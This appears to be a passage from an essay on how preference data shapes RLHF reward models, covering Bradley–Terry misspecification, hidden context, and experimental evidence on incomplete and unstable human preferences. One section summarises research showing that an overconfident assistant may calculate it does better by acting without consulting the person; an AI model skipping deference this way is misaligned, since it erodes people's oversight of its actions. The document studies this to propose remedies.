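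In a test of this on artificial data about 16 items, one set of answers followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other violated it, but the best-fitting scores were the same for both. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the answers that followed the model and 6.6 for those that didn't. Yet the scores converged on their target about equally well in both cases, so convergence as the data grow is not evidence that the model describes the person.

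A person's choices can follow a Bradley–Terry model perfectly at any one moment and still not fit a single such model overall. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several. The proof concerns a population of different users, but the mathematics is the same for one person whose priorities shift from question to question.

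### Which pairs people see

The fit weights each pair by how often it comes up, so the developer's choice of questions changes the scores. The table below keeps the same person and r(B) = 0, and varies only the questions.

| Questions | r(A+) | r(A) | Predicted chance of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 1.20 | −0.59 | 64% |
| All three, with "A+ or A?" ten times as often | 2.27 | −1.27 | 78% |
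| Only "A+ or B?" and "A or B?" | 0.51 | 0 | 50% |
| Only "A+ or B?" and "A+ or A?" | 0.51 | falls without limit | approaches 100% |

The second row is the strangest because asking "A+ or A?" more often pushes A further below B, even though the answer never varies and has nothing to do with B.

In the last row A never wins, so lowering its score further always makes the data slightly more probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which an option wins every comparison and its estimated score goes to infinity. A penalty on large scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues add, keeps the scores finite, but the strength of the penalty then partly determines how far apart they are.

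Other work has found the same sensitivity. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three outputs. Raising one output's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, and they stress that unlimited data would not fix this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests direct preference optimisation on three options. The method raised the average reward when each pair was compared ten times, but it could lower the reward and reverse preferences when the counts were uneven.

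The Borda result also depends on even sampling. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) applies this kind of training to language models that predict outcomes, with most candidates drawn from the model's own predictions. The resulting order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

### What an even split can mean

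Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't part of the reward model's input. The momentary weight on candour is one example. Others are facts that only the person can see, the identity of the annotator, the criterion they were applying, and plain error. The learner sees only the average over all of these:

P(x over y) = the share of hidden contexts in which x comes out ahead, with ties counted as half

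Very different groups of people can therefore split evenly between A and B. The table lists some possible causes and what each would imply for the other two questions.

| Why A and B split evenly | A+ over B | A+ over A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: the weight is exactly 0.5, so the person guesses | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict: any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 seems acceptable | 62.5% | 100% |
| Ignorance: the person can only guess, between 0.3 and 0.7, how likely the writer is to be thick-skinned | 62.5% | 100% |
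| Instability: the weight is 0.4 on half of days and 0.6 on the rest | 50% | 100% |
| Pooling: one annotator's weight is 0.3 and another's is 0.7 | 50% | 100% |
| Noise: the person clicks without reading | 50% | 50% |

These cases call for different responses. Someone who clicks without reading, for example, needs a better-designed task, not more facts about the writer.

The improved reply separates some of the causes, but it can't separate instability from pooling. It also can't separate conflict from ignorance, because they produce identical answers to all three questions. The differences in the table also depend on the exact weights. For example, a conflicted person who only drew weights of 0.3 or 0.7 would look just like the two pooled annotators.

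Asking about more pairs doesn't solve the problem in general. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites a proof that a mixture of reward functions can't be identified from binary preferences without further context. Menus of three or more options can provide some of the missing information by showing which choices go together.

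In practice, the learner's training data may not show this split. If an annotator answers "A or B?" only once, the data contain a single winner. Halpern and colleagues note that when there are several answers, many developers keep only the majority verdict and treat the rest as noise. Doing so here would turn this person's 62.5% rate of choosing A+ over B into 100%.

### A rational person who looks irrational

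*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes how forced answers affect an AI assistant that has to decide when to consult the person it is helping. The assistant models the person as having one utility function and making random errors, but the person actually has two, u₁ and u₂, with no fixed rate of exchange between them.

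When the person has to choose, they draw a weight w on u₁ from a bell-shaped distribution with mean t and a small standard deviation τ. (Formally it is a beta distribution, which is close to a normal one when τ is small.) Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which option x exceeds option y on the two utilities. The person picks x if

wD₁ + (1 − w)D₂ > 0

Writing w as t + τz, where z is a standard normal variable, turns the left-hand side into

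tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂ + τz(D₁ − D₂)

which has a fixed part and a random part. The chance that the total is positive is therefore approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂] / (τ|D₁ − D₂|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone with the single utility function tu₁ + (1 − t)u₂ who made random errors would have choice probabilities of the same form. The assistant will therefore treat the changes of answer as mistakes. But the person is consistent wherever their preferences exist, and when x is better on both utilities they always pick x.

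The formula differs from an ordinary error model only in that the apparent error depends on the pair. If u₁ is candour and u₂ is kindness, then for A and B, D₁ is 5 and D₂ is −5, so |D₁ − D₂| is 10 and the answers vary a lot. For A+ and A, both differences are 0.5, so |D₁ − D₂| is 0 and the answers never vary. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the same amount of noise for every pair, so it could not fit the three rates above.

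Drawing a weight is only one way to make a forced choice. Benavoli and colleagues also mention research on two-stage choice, in which people first narrow the options to those they can't rank, then apply a secondary criterion. If that criterion is "when in doubt, be gentle", the person will choose B over both A and A+ every time. These choices contain no inconsistency to reveal that the person couldn't rank the options, so the model will infer a strong preference for B.

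### Whether the assistant should ask

In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the assistant can put a new option into effect, leave the status quo alone, or defer to the person. Suppose that B is the status quo, A+ is the new option, and the assistant is certain that the person's utility is the one with t = 0.5. It then values A+ at 6 and B at 5.5. If it switches to A+ without asking, it expects 6. If it asks, the person picks A+ in 62.5% of cases, and it expects

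0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 5.5 ≈ 5.81

So the assistant does better by its own estimate if it doesn't ask, because it counts each choice of B as a loss of half a point. The same holds for any two options that it values differently, as long as the person sometimes picks the one with the lower value. But the person has no preference between A+ and B, so picking B isn't a mistake.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forcing a rational person to compare incomparable options leads an assistant with no uncertainty about the person's utilities to avoid supervision. If the assistant is unsure of those utilities and believes that the person makes no errors, deferring is always at least as good as acting alone, because the person will pick the better option. If the assistant is unsure but also sees errors, whether it should defer depends on whether its own uncertainty or the person's errors have the larger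 effect. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, an assistant that used only its best estimate never deferred, while assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. Forced answers therefore weaken an assistant's reason to defer, but remove it completely only if the assistant is overconfident.

They fix this by letting the person call options incomparable and having the assistant keep the two utilities separate. Switching from (3, 8) to (8.5, 3.5) then raises one utility and lowers the other, so it no longer beats asking. They prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated in this version of the game, whether or not the assistant is uncertain.

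This is weaker than showing that the assistant will defer, because switching without asking is also undominated in this example. The assistant would need a further rule, such as Bewley's inertia, to choose one. The guarantee also no longer holds if the person makes ordinary mistakes as well as facing incomparable options.

### How much a wrong scale costs

A developer could reply that none of this matters much, because a reward model is meant to pick good outputs, not to describe anyone's psychology. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly argues that a reward model has to rank outputs reliably but doesn't have to predict choice probabilities accurately.

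The candour example gives this defence some support. Suppose every pair comes up equally often and one reply is better than another at every acceptable weight. Whenever the worse reply beats a third reply, the better one does too, and the better one also wins when the two are compared directly. It therefore has the higher average win rate and, by the Borda result, the higher score. Like Aumann's single utility function, the fitted ranking keeps all the person's preferences but adds others.

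If all three replies are available, the model picks A+, and the person doesn't prefer either of the others to it. If only A and B are available, the model picks B, which is also undominated. If the developer only wants the reply that wins most often on average, the Borda order is the right one, no matter how wrong the scale is.

Uneven sampling can break this guarantee. For example, the options might also include A−, a slightly worse version of A that scores (7.5, 2.5), and the developer might ask only three questions.

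| Question | The person's answers | What the scores must do |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or B? | A+ in 62.5% | A+ is 0.51 above B |
| A− or B? | A− in 37.5% | A− is 0.51 below B |
| A or A−? | A in 100% | A is as far above A− as the penalty on large scores allows |

A has to be only 1.02 above A− to overtake A+, and a gap of that size corresponds to a win rate of just 73%. With a light penalty and plenty of data, the model will rank A above A+, although the person prefers A+ at every weight. A real reward model might avoid this particular mistake, because it reads the replies and could learn from other prompts that such edits are improvements. But real comparison data are sparse, so most pairs of outputs never meet directly. (Simulations that compare forced answers with reports of indecision, covered later, give some idea of the losses.)

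The defence also assumes that the developer cares how often an output wins, not by how much. Casper and colleagues give the example of an action that an evaluator always values at 1, and another that the evaluator values at 10 in 40% of cases but overlooks and values at 0 in the rest. The first action wins 60% of comparisons, even though the second has the higher average value. A person with conflicting values can produce the same pattern if one side usually wins narrowly and the other occasionally wins by a lot.

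Later training can also turn a small error in the scores into a large change in behaviour. In the standard setup that Halpern and colleagues describe, the ideal trained model produces output y with a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(β r(y))

where a larger β means stronger optimisation. Suppose that the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and that the reward model has the scores from the first fit, with B ahead by 0.59. Between these two replies, the trained model writes B 64% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 5 and 99.7% when β is 10. The person had no preference between a blunt reply and a gentle one, but now gets the gentle one almost every time. If the developer had tested an improved version of B instead of A, it would have been the blunt one.

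## How common are gaps in people's preferences?

How much forced answers distort a reward model depends on how often people have no preference to report. Economists have tried to measure this since the 1980s, usually with small gambles. Their estimates of the share of people with at least one gap in their preferences range from about 10% to 98%, depending on the method.

A forced choice can look the same whether or not the person has a preference, and collecting more choices doesn't solve the problem. If preferences are complete, someone who chooses x from a menu ranks it at least as high as everything else there, and a researcher can check whether these rankings contradict each other. If preferences may be incomplete, choosing x shows only that the person prefers nothing else on the menu to it, so any series of choices is consistent with having no preferences at all. Knowing which options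 the person would never choose from a menu helps, because the person must prefer something else on the menu to each one. But the researcher still has to work out what that preferred option is, and even four candidates in each of ten menus give more than a million combinations.

Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without completeness, this kind of test becomes computationally hard and may require infinite data. They propose tests for cases where the researcher sees only some of the options a person would choose, and use these tests to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing experiments.

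Most experimenters therefore let participants do something besides choose, such as saying that they don't know, paying to postpone the choice, letting chance decide or naming a range. Someone with complete preferences could also have reasons to do any of these.

### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti wanted people to report gaps directly and to have a reason to answer carefully. They told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings, ignoring any "I don't know" answers, and then choose for them between two gambles they hadn't been asked about. They couldn't just give people the gamble they ranked higher, because someone who answers "I don't know" hasn't ranked either one higher. Picking a gamble at random in those cases would have given people who like leaving things to chance a reason to say they didn't know.

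The main sample was 639 people recruited online, who compared pairs of gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day was a verb and another if it wasn't. Participants compared each of two reference gambles with the same 25 gambles. One reference gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble first, rank the two equally or say they didn't know. In another part of the experiment, they answered the same 50 questions but had to rank one gamble first.

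When they had the option, 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all comparisons got that answer. Those who used it did so 3.3 times on average, and no one used it more than 17 times. The share of people with a gap depends heavily on how many questions they answer. If everyone had the same 3% chance of saying "I don't know" to each question, about three-quarters of them would do so at least once in 48 questions. The actual figure of 39% means some people were much more likely to say it than others.

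Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a reference gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and less than 1% said they didn't know. People also said "I don't know" about gambles whose payoffs were further apart than those of the gambles they ranked equally. This resembles the candour example, where the person can easily compare two versions of a blunt reply but can't rank a blunt reply against a gentle one.

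Most of these gaps don't seem to come from uncertainty about the odds. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% reported a gap. They conclude that the gaps come mainly from imprecise attitudes to risk, which more facts about the gambles would not resolve.

The share of people who reported a gap rose to 76% in a version with 200 new participants and more complex gambles. But this version also hid some of the payoffs. In one question, both gambles paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb. If it was, one paid x dollars and the other y, and participants knew only that x and y were between 0 and 20. On this question, 36% said they didn't know. When participants also had to work out payoffs from formulas containing x and y, about half said this. So the 76% includes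 people who lacked facts or found the arithmetic hard, and isn't an estimate of how many have gaps in their preferences about complex gambles.

Earlier studies that allowed similar answers got very different results. Nielsen and Rigotti report that about 10% of people showed indecision in experiments by Cohen, Jaffray and Said in the 1980s, but 87% said they were unsure at least once in a 2015 study by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer. The 2015 study asked people to compare a gamble with sums of money that rose in small steps. Some of these sums were bound to be close to what the gamble was worth to the person, so people could often have answered "unsure" because the two options were too close in value for them to tell which they preferred.

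Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme doesn't guarantee that answering honestly is in participants' best interest. They add that someone who would most like a random choice between two gambles can't express this preference through the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that people could misunderstand or try to manipulate the algorithm, but found little sign of it. Of the participants who never said "I don't know", 91% explained that they always preferred one gamble, and less than 1% said they distrusted the algorithm. Karni and Vierø have proposed payment schemes that would give people an incentive to reveal how incomplete their preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes.

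### Gaps that people don't report

Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for gaps that people might not be aware of. When participants had ranked one gamble above another in the free part of the experiment, they reversed that ranking 14% of the time in the forced part, and 95% of participants did so at least once. If these reversals reveal hidden gaps, 98% of participants had at least one gap, reported or not.

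The 98% figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because each person had about 45 free rankings to reverse. Someone with only a 6% chance of reversing each one would have a 94% chance of reversing at least one. The 14% figure is more informative, but ordinary mistakes could also produce it. If people with complete preferences gave the wrong answer 8% of the time, their two answers would disagree about 15% of the time. In questions where one gamble paid more whatever the word was, people made mistakes more often than that, failing to rank the better gamble first 11% of the time.

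The pattern of reversals is better evidence for hidden gaps. People reversed most often on the questions to which other people most often said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Random carelessness would not produce this pattern. But people with complete preferences could produce it if they felt unsure and made more mistakes when two gambles were worth nearly the same to them.

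Forced answers also led to more circular rankings, where someone ranks p above q, q above r and r above p. These made up 4.0% of the cases Nielsen and Rigotti checked in the forced part and 1.7% in the free part (3.3% if circles that included a tie are counted). They suggest that gaps and ties explain about a third of the forced circles, because 29% involved a pair that the person had called equal or said they couldn't rank. But so did 22% of the non-circular rankings, so the true share is probably much lower.

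### Paying to postpone

Someone who can't choose between two options may put off the decision. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither.

They also describe a 2006 design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which people must give up a small improvement to delay a choice. A person can commit to a slightly improved gamble, commit to a slightly improved sum of money, or wait a week and then choose between the original gamble and the original sum. Someone who prefers the gamble should take the improved gamble now, and someone who is indifferent should take either improved option. Danan and Ziegelmeyer count a person as having a gap if they turn down both to choose later. But a person with complete preferences may also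 wait, if they expect their tastes to change or just like to keep their options open.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed 282 people every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. Of these, 128 had to choose a headset each time, while 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had postponed their choice from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and those who changed their mind after choosing paid £4 or £6.

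About 35% of those who could postpone did so at least once, and people postponed about 16% of the decisions overall. Eight people who postponed almost every time made about 30% of the postponements. For 81% of those who postponed, the best explanation was that they chose only when they preferred one headset to all the others on the menu, and 30% followed this rule perfectly. One person chose headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but postponed when offered only v and z or all four headsets.

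People who could postpone were also more consistent when they did choose. Of them, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. A contradiction means choosing x when y was available, then y when x was available. But people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for how easily random choices would avoid contradictions, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to 4.

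The difference was concentrated among indecisive people. Costa-Gomes and colleagues used a personality questionnaire to compare the most indecisive third of participants with the most decisive third. Among the most indecisive, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could postpone. Among the most decisive, the figures were 70% and 72%. We would expect this pattern if people with gaps in their preferences chose arbitrarily when forced to choose.

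But people postponed for other reasons too. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed at least one decision when the menu contained only one headset and there was nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, but the main results hold with them included. Winners in the first experiment could also try on the headsets before making a final choice, so people who postponed might have been paying for information. This probably wasn't their main reason, because people postponed about as often in the second experiment, where they couldn't try anything on.

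Halevy and colleagues add that people may postpone because their preferences are unstable or because they need time to work out what they want. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, even though they learned nothing new about the headsets. In a separate experiment with pairs of money gambles, people who could postpone were not significantly more consistent overall than those who couldn't. The headset results may therefore not apply even to the gambles that most of this research uses.

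### Letting chance decide

People who can't rank two options may be happy to toss a coin to choose between them. Nielsen and Rigotti cite work by Agranov and Ortoleva in which between 50% and 75% of people chose to randomise in ways consistent with a gap in their preferences. But randomising can also be a sensible hedge. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you can bet on either colour. If you toss a coin to pick the colour, you have a 50% chance of winning, regardless of the proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds could therefore strictly prefer the coin toss to either bet, even if their preferences are complete.

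Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to distinguish gaps in people's preferences from hedging. People chose between a bet with unknown odds and a lottery with known odds, and the known odds changed between questions. They could also let a random device choose for them.

Under a common assumption called *certainty independence*, people with complete preferences should have no reason to use the device in more than one of these questions. Suppose someone values the bet as much as a 40% chance of winning. If the lottery has a 50% chance, an even mixture of the two is worth as much as a 45% chance, so the lottery alone is better. If the lottery has a 30% chance, the mixture is worth as much as a 35% chance, so the bet alone is better. The device is as good as choosing directly only when the lottery's chance of winning is exactly 40%.

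About half of the participants used the randomising device more than once, so either their preferences were incomplete or they violated certainty independence. In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl tested whether people would pay a small amount to use it. People who randomise to hedge should be willing to pay, but those who randomise because they can't compare the options need not be. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of those who randomised repeatedly were never willing to pay, and about a third always were. If the same proportions hold in the first experiment, gaps in preferences would explain the behaviour of about a quarter of its participants.

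According to the published summary of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, mistakes, distorted perceptions of probability and insensitivity to small differences can't explain the results. But someone might refuse to pay for a hedge because they value it at less than it costs, so a refusal isn't conclusive evidence of a gap in their preferences.

### Naming a range

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment that didn't require people to recognise or report gaps in their preferences. They asked 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto to bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. The prize was always 30 Canadian dollars, so students only had to consider their chance of winning, and any gaps would come from their beliefs about the shapes.

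Each round had three questions:

1. The student compares a bet on the left shape with lotteries whose chance of winning ranges from 0% to 100%, and sets a lower and an upper limit. The computer then draws a lottery at random. If its chance of winning is below the lower limit, the student gets the bet, and if it is above the upper limit, the student gets the lottery. In between, a coin toss decides.
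2. The student does the same for a bet on the right shape.
3. The student bets on the left shape, bets on the right shape, or chooses a probability for a random mix of the two bets.

A randomly selected question determined whether the student won the prize. Someone who is 60% sure that the left shape is larger should set both limits at 60% for the left bet and 40% for the right bet, leaving no range between them. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case might also leave no range, setting both limits at 45% for each bet.

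Now suppose that a student sets limits of 45% and 55% for both bets and chooses an even mix in the third question. Let L be the bet on the left shape and R the bet on the right. At the upper limit, the student accepts a coin toss between the bet and a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, when they could have had the lottery for certain. If their preferences are complete, this implies

½L + ½(55%) ≽ 55%

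½R + ½(55%) ≽ 55%

Economists often assume that preferences are *convex*, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. An even mixture of the two left-hand sides gives the student the 55% lottery half the time and an even mix of L and R the other half. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the mix of L and R has a 50% chance of winning. Overall, the chance is

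½ × 55% + ½ × 50% = 52.5%

The student would therefore have to consider a 52.5% chance of winning the prize to be at least as good as a 55% chance, which is impossible for anyone who wants to win.

The first step of the argument assumes that preferences are complete. If they can be incomplete, accepting the coin toss shows only that the student doesn't prefer the lottery, and the contradiction disappears. Bewley's theory can explain these answers if people randomise when they can't rank two options. Someone who puts the chance that the left shape is larger at between 45% and 55% would set exactly these limits for both bets and might well choose the even mix.

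In this example, the ranges alone rule out every complete and convex preference. The even mix adds a second contradiction for the *multiple-prior* models, a narrower class in which people have complete preferences but consider several possible probabilities. Halevy and colleagues prove that under these models, someone who gives a bet no more than half the weight in the mix can't set its upper limit above 50%. The two upper limits also can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 110%.

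Students set at least one range in 41% of rounds. In those rounds, their answers were inconsistent with the multiple-prior models 90% of the time and with all complete and convex preferences 43% of the time. Across all 12 rounds, with or without a range, 73% of students gave answers inconsistent with complete and convex preferences at least once, and 42% did so in three or more. The results were similar among students who did well on a quiz about the rules, 63% of whom gave such answers at least once.

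Halevy and colleagues also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles that had almost the same areas. Students did about equally well on both, betting correctly 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But half of the students valued both bets at exactly 50% for the squares, while only 18% did for the rectangles. The share who set a range was 32% for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. Students can compare squares by looking at one side, but have to combine two lengths to compare rectangles. This suggests that weighing more attributes can produce gaps instead of ties, even when the right answer is no harder to find.

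These tests assume convexity and, in some cases, a weak form of transitivity, so a rejection could mean that one of these assumptions fails rather than completeness. Halevy and colleagues argue that other explanations, including confusion, mistakes and enjoyment of randomising, don't account for the results. They add that their method could miss some gaps, because someone who worked out the combined effect of all the possible lotteries would never set a range.

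### Rare or unreported?

The main estimates differ more in how many people have a gap than in what they imply about a typical question.

| Study | What counts as a gap | People with at least one | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti | saying "I don't know" about a pair of gambles | 39% | about 3% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | postponing the choice of a headset | 35% | about 16% |
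| Halevy and colleagues | answers that no complete and convex preference allows | 73% | about 21% |

(Cettolin and Riedl's figure of about a quarter isn't in the table because it counts only people who randomised more than once.)

Nielsen and Rigotti think gaps are uncommon enough in simple gambles for forced choices to approximate people's tastes fairly well. Bouacida's results also suggest that gaps matter less than they might seem to. In a study that identified when people found more than one option acceptable, complete preferences could explain 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for gaps explained no more. Allowing preferences to depend on the menu of options explained 96%.

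On the other hand, people can only report gaps they notice, so Nielsen and Rigotti's data allow for a wide range of estimates. If all the reversals were mistakes, gaps would affect only about 3% of comparisons. If none were mistakes and people chose at random whenever they had an unnoticed gap, their two answers in those cases would agree half the time by chance. A reversal rate of 14% would then mean that 28% of their free rankings involved an unnoticed gap. Adding the gaps they reported brings the total to nearly 30% of comparisons.

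The true figure for simple gambles is probably closer to 3% than to 30%, because people made so many mistakes even when one gamble was clearly better. It is still probably above 3%, because reversals were most common on the questions that other people said they couldn't answer.

Inconsistency is a poor measure of how many gaps go unreported, because almost everyone fails a strict enough test. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets as the prices changed. Only 20 (13%) made choices perfectly consistent with maximising a utility function. If every inconsistency counted as a gap, the other 87% would have one, but mistakes or changes of mind could also explain their choices.

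### From gambles to replies

Gambles are convenient to study because money gives every outcome a common unit, and researchers can specify the odds exactly. But people who judge two replies have to weigh qualities like accuracy, tone and kindness, which have no common unit. Nielsen and Rigotti expect gaps to be more common among complex options with several dimensions, and the results for rectangles fit this. The headsets, which differed in brand, features and design, resemble replies more than gambles do, but people can postpone a purchase even when they can rank the two headsets.

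The rate of gaps depends on which pairs of replies people see, so no single rate would apply to all replies. Suppose that, in the candour example, the differences in candour and kindness between two replies are equally likely to point in any direction. The table shows how many pairs would then be incomparable for people with different ranges of acceptable weights.

| Acceptable weights on candour | Incomparable pairs |
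|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 2.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0 to 1 | 50% |

If the developer only compared replies with versions that were better in both respects, every pair would be comparable, even for someone who accepted any weight from 0 to 1. If every pair traded candour against kindness, the share for someone with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would double to 48%. Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of their gambles because they expected people to find them hard to compare, so even their 3% isn't an estimate for gambles in general.

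Moral judgements differ from gambles in other ways. People who choose between gambles are deciding what to do with their own money, and they bear the cost of a bad answer. People who judge a moral dilemma or a reply to a stranger may be weighing other people's interests, usually with nothing at stake for themselves. They may also feel that they ought to have an opinion, which would make them less willing to admit to a gap. (Researchers have asked people the same moral questions repeatedly, which gives more direct evidence about these judgements.)

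Voting is a more realistic test but harder to interpret. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) developed a method that uses only the overall share of people who choose each option, and applied it to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. With a suitable outside variable, the method can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. But a developer learning one person's values also needs to know which comparisons that person can't make, and overall shares don't reveal this.

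Annotators might also say "I can't decide" just to save time. Nielsen and Rigotti found no sign of this with gambles, where people took an average of 10.5 seconds to say "I don't know" and 8.8 seconds to rank one gamble first. But their participants had a reason to answer carefully, because their rankings could affect their pay. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per comparison would have more reason to use "I can't decide" as a shortcut.

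## Do people give the same answer twice?

People often answer differently when they face the same choice again. They reversed about one in seven of their rankings of simple gambles, and moral choices and judgements of AI-written replies can be even less stable. A changed answer doesn't prove that someone had no preference, because it can have at least four causes. The person may have made a random error, filled a gap in their preferences differently each time, or changed their mind. Something about the question, such as its wording or format, may also have influenced their answer.

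### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different pattern when someone answers "A or B?" more than once.

| Cause | Same question, minutes later | Same question, weeks later | New wording or format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | sometimes changes | changes about as often | changes about as often |
| A gap filled differently each time | often changes | changes about as often | changes about as often |
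| A changed mind | stays the same | changes, then stays changed | matches the latest answer |
| An effect of the question | stays the same | stays the same | changes, mostly in one direction |

The order of the answers also helps distinguish a change of mind from random choice. Suppose someone picks A in five of ten sessions and B in the other five. Their answers switch once if they changed their mind once, but five times on average if the order is random.

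Random errors and gaps can both change an answer within minutes, so repeating "A or B?" won't separate them. Asking about A+, a slightly improved A, might. In the candour example, someone who draws a new weight between 0.3 and 0.7 each time will answer "A+ or B?" differently the second time in 47% of cases (2 × 0.625 × 0.375), but will always choose A+ over A. For someone with a fixed weight of 0.5, A+ is half a point better than both A and B, so they will make mistakes equally often on both questions if mistakes depend only on how close the two replies are in value. Like the two-sided test, this one fails if unlike replies are harder to compare than two drafts of the same reply.

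Repeating a question can also fail to reveal a gap in a person's preferences if they always fill it the same way or remember their last answer and repeat it.

### How the question changes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer bet but then named a higher selling price for the riskier one. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) reversed their preference every time they chose the safer bet.

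Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choosing with *matching*, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. One road-safety programme would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other participants filled in one of the two costs instead. Someone who finds the first programme as attractive as the second at $40 million should reject it at $55 million. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for the first programme. Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the more important attribute extra weight when they choose. If people do the same when comparing replies, pairwise comparisons will exaggerate whichever quality seems most important, and collecting more of them will not correct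 this.

People can also rank two options differently depending on whether they see them together. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second, but people who saw both offered $19 and $27. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see the alternative. Scoring replies one at a time could therefore produce a different ranking from comparing them in pairs.

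People's answers can change when only the description of the options changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of *framing* (1981), people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option when they read that 200 people would be saved, but 22% did when they read that 400 would die.

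### Constructed or badly measured?

Slovic and others concluded that people often construct preferences when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. On this view, neither the choice nor the price reveals a "true" ranking of two bets, because the person had no ranking until they answered.

The main reply is that people do have values, but unfamiliar questions measure them badly. The economist Charles Plott argued in the 1990s that people discover their preferences through practice and with good incentives. But he and David Grether had already found that preference reversals persisted when people played for real money.

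In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take a position between these views. They think that people have genuine preferences on some questions, construct preferences on others, and sometimes answer without having an opinion. They expect a genuine preference to last over time, survive rewording, predict what the person does and fit with their related attitudes. They accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer could treat this as a weak preference, provided the variation comes from considerations that matter. A reward model shouldn't learn variation that comes from wording or presentation order.

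*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers more direct evidence that people construct their preferences. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. People failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised the reply they had rejected.

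This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the page displayed only one reply. People had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen, and someone can have a clear preference and still forget it. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces, and switching their choices influenced what they chose later. Those results are better evidence that asking can create a preference, because people's later choices changed, not just their memories.

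Stable answers can't settle the debate by themselves, because someone who constructs an answer from the same cues each time will be consistent as long as the question stays the same. The stronger test is whether their answers also agree across different wordings and formats.

### Repeated moral choices

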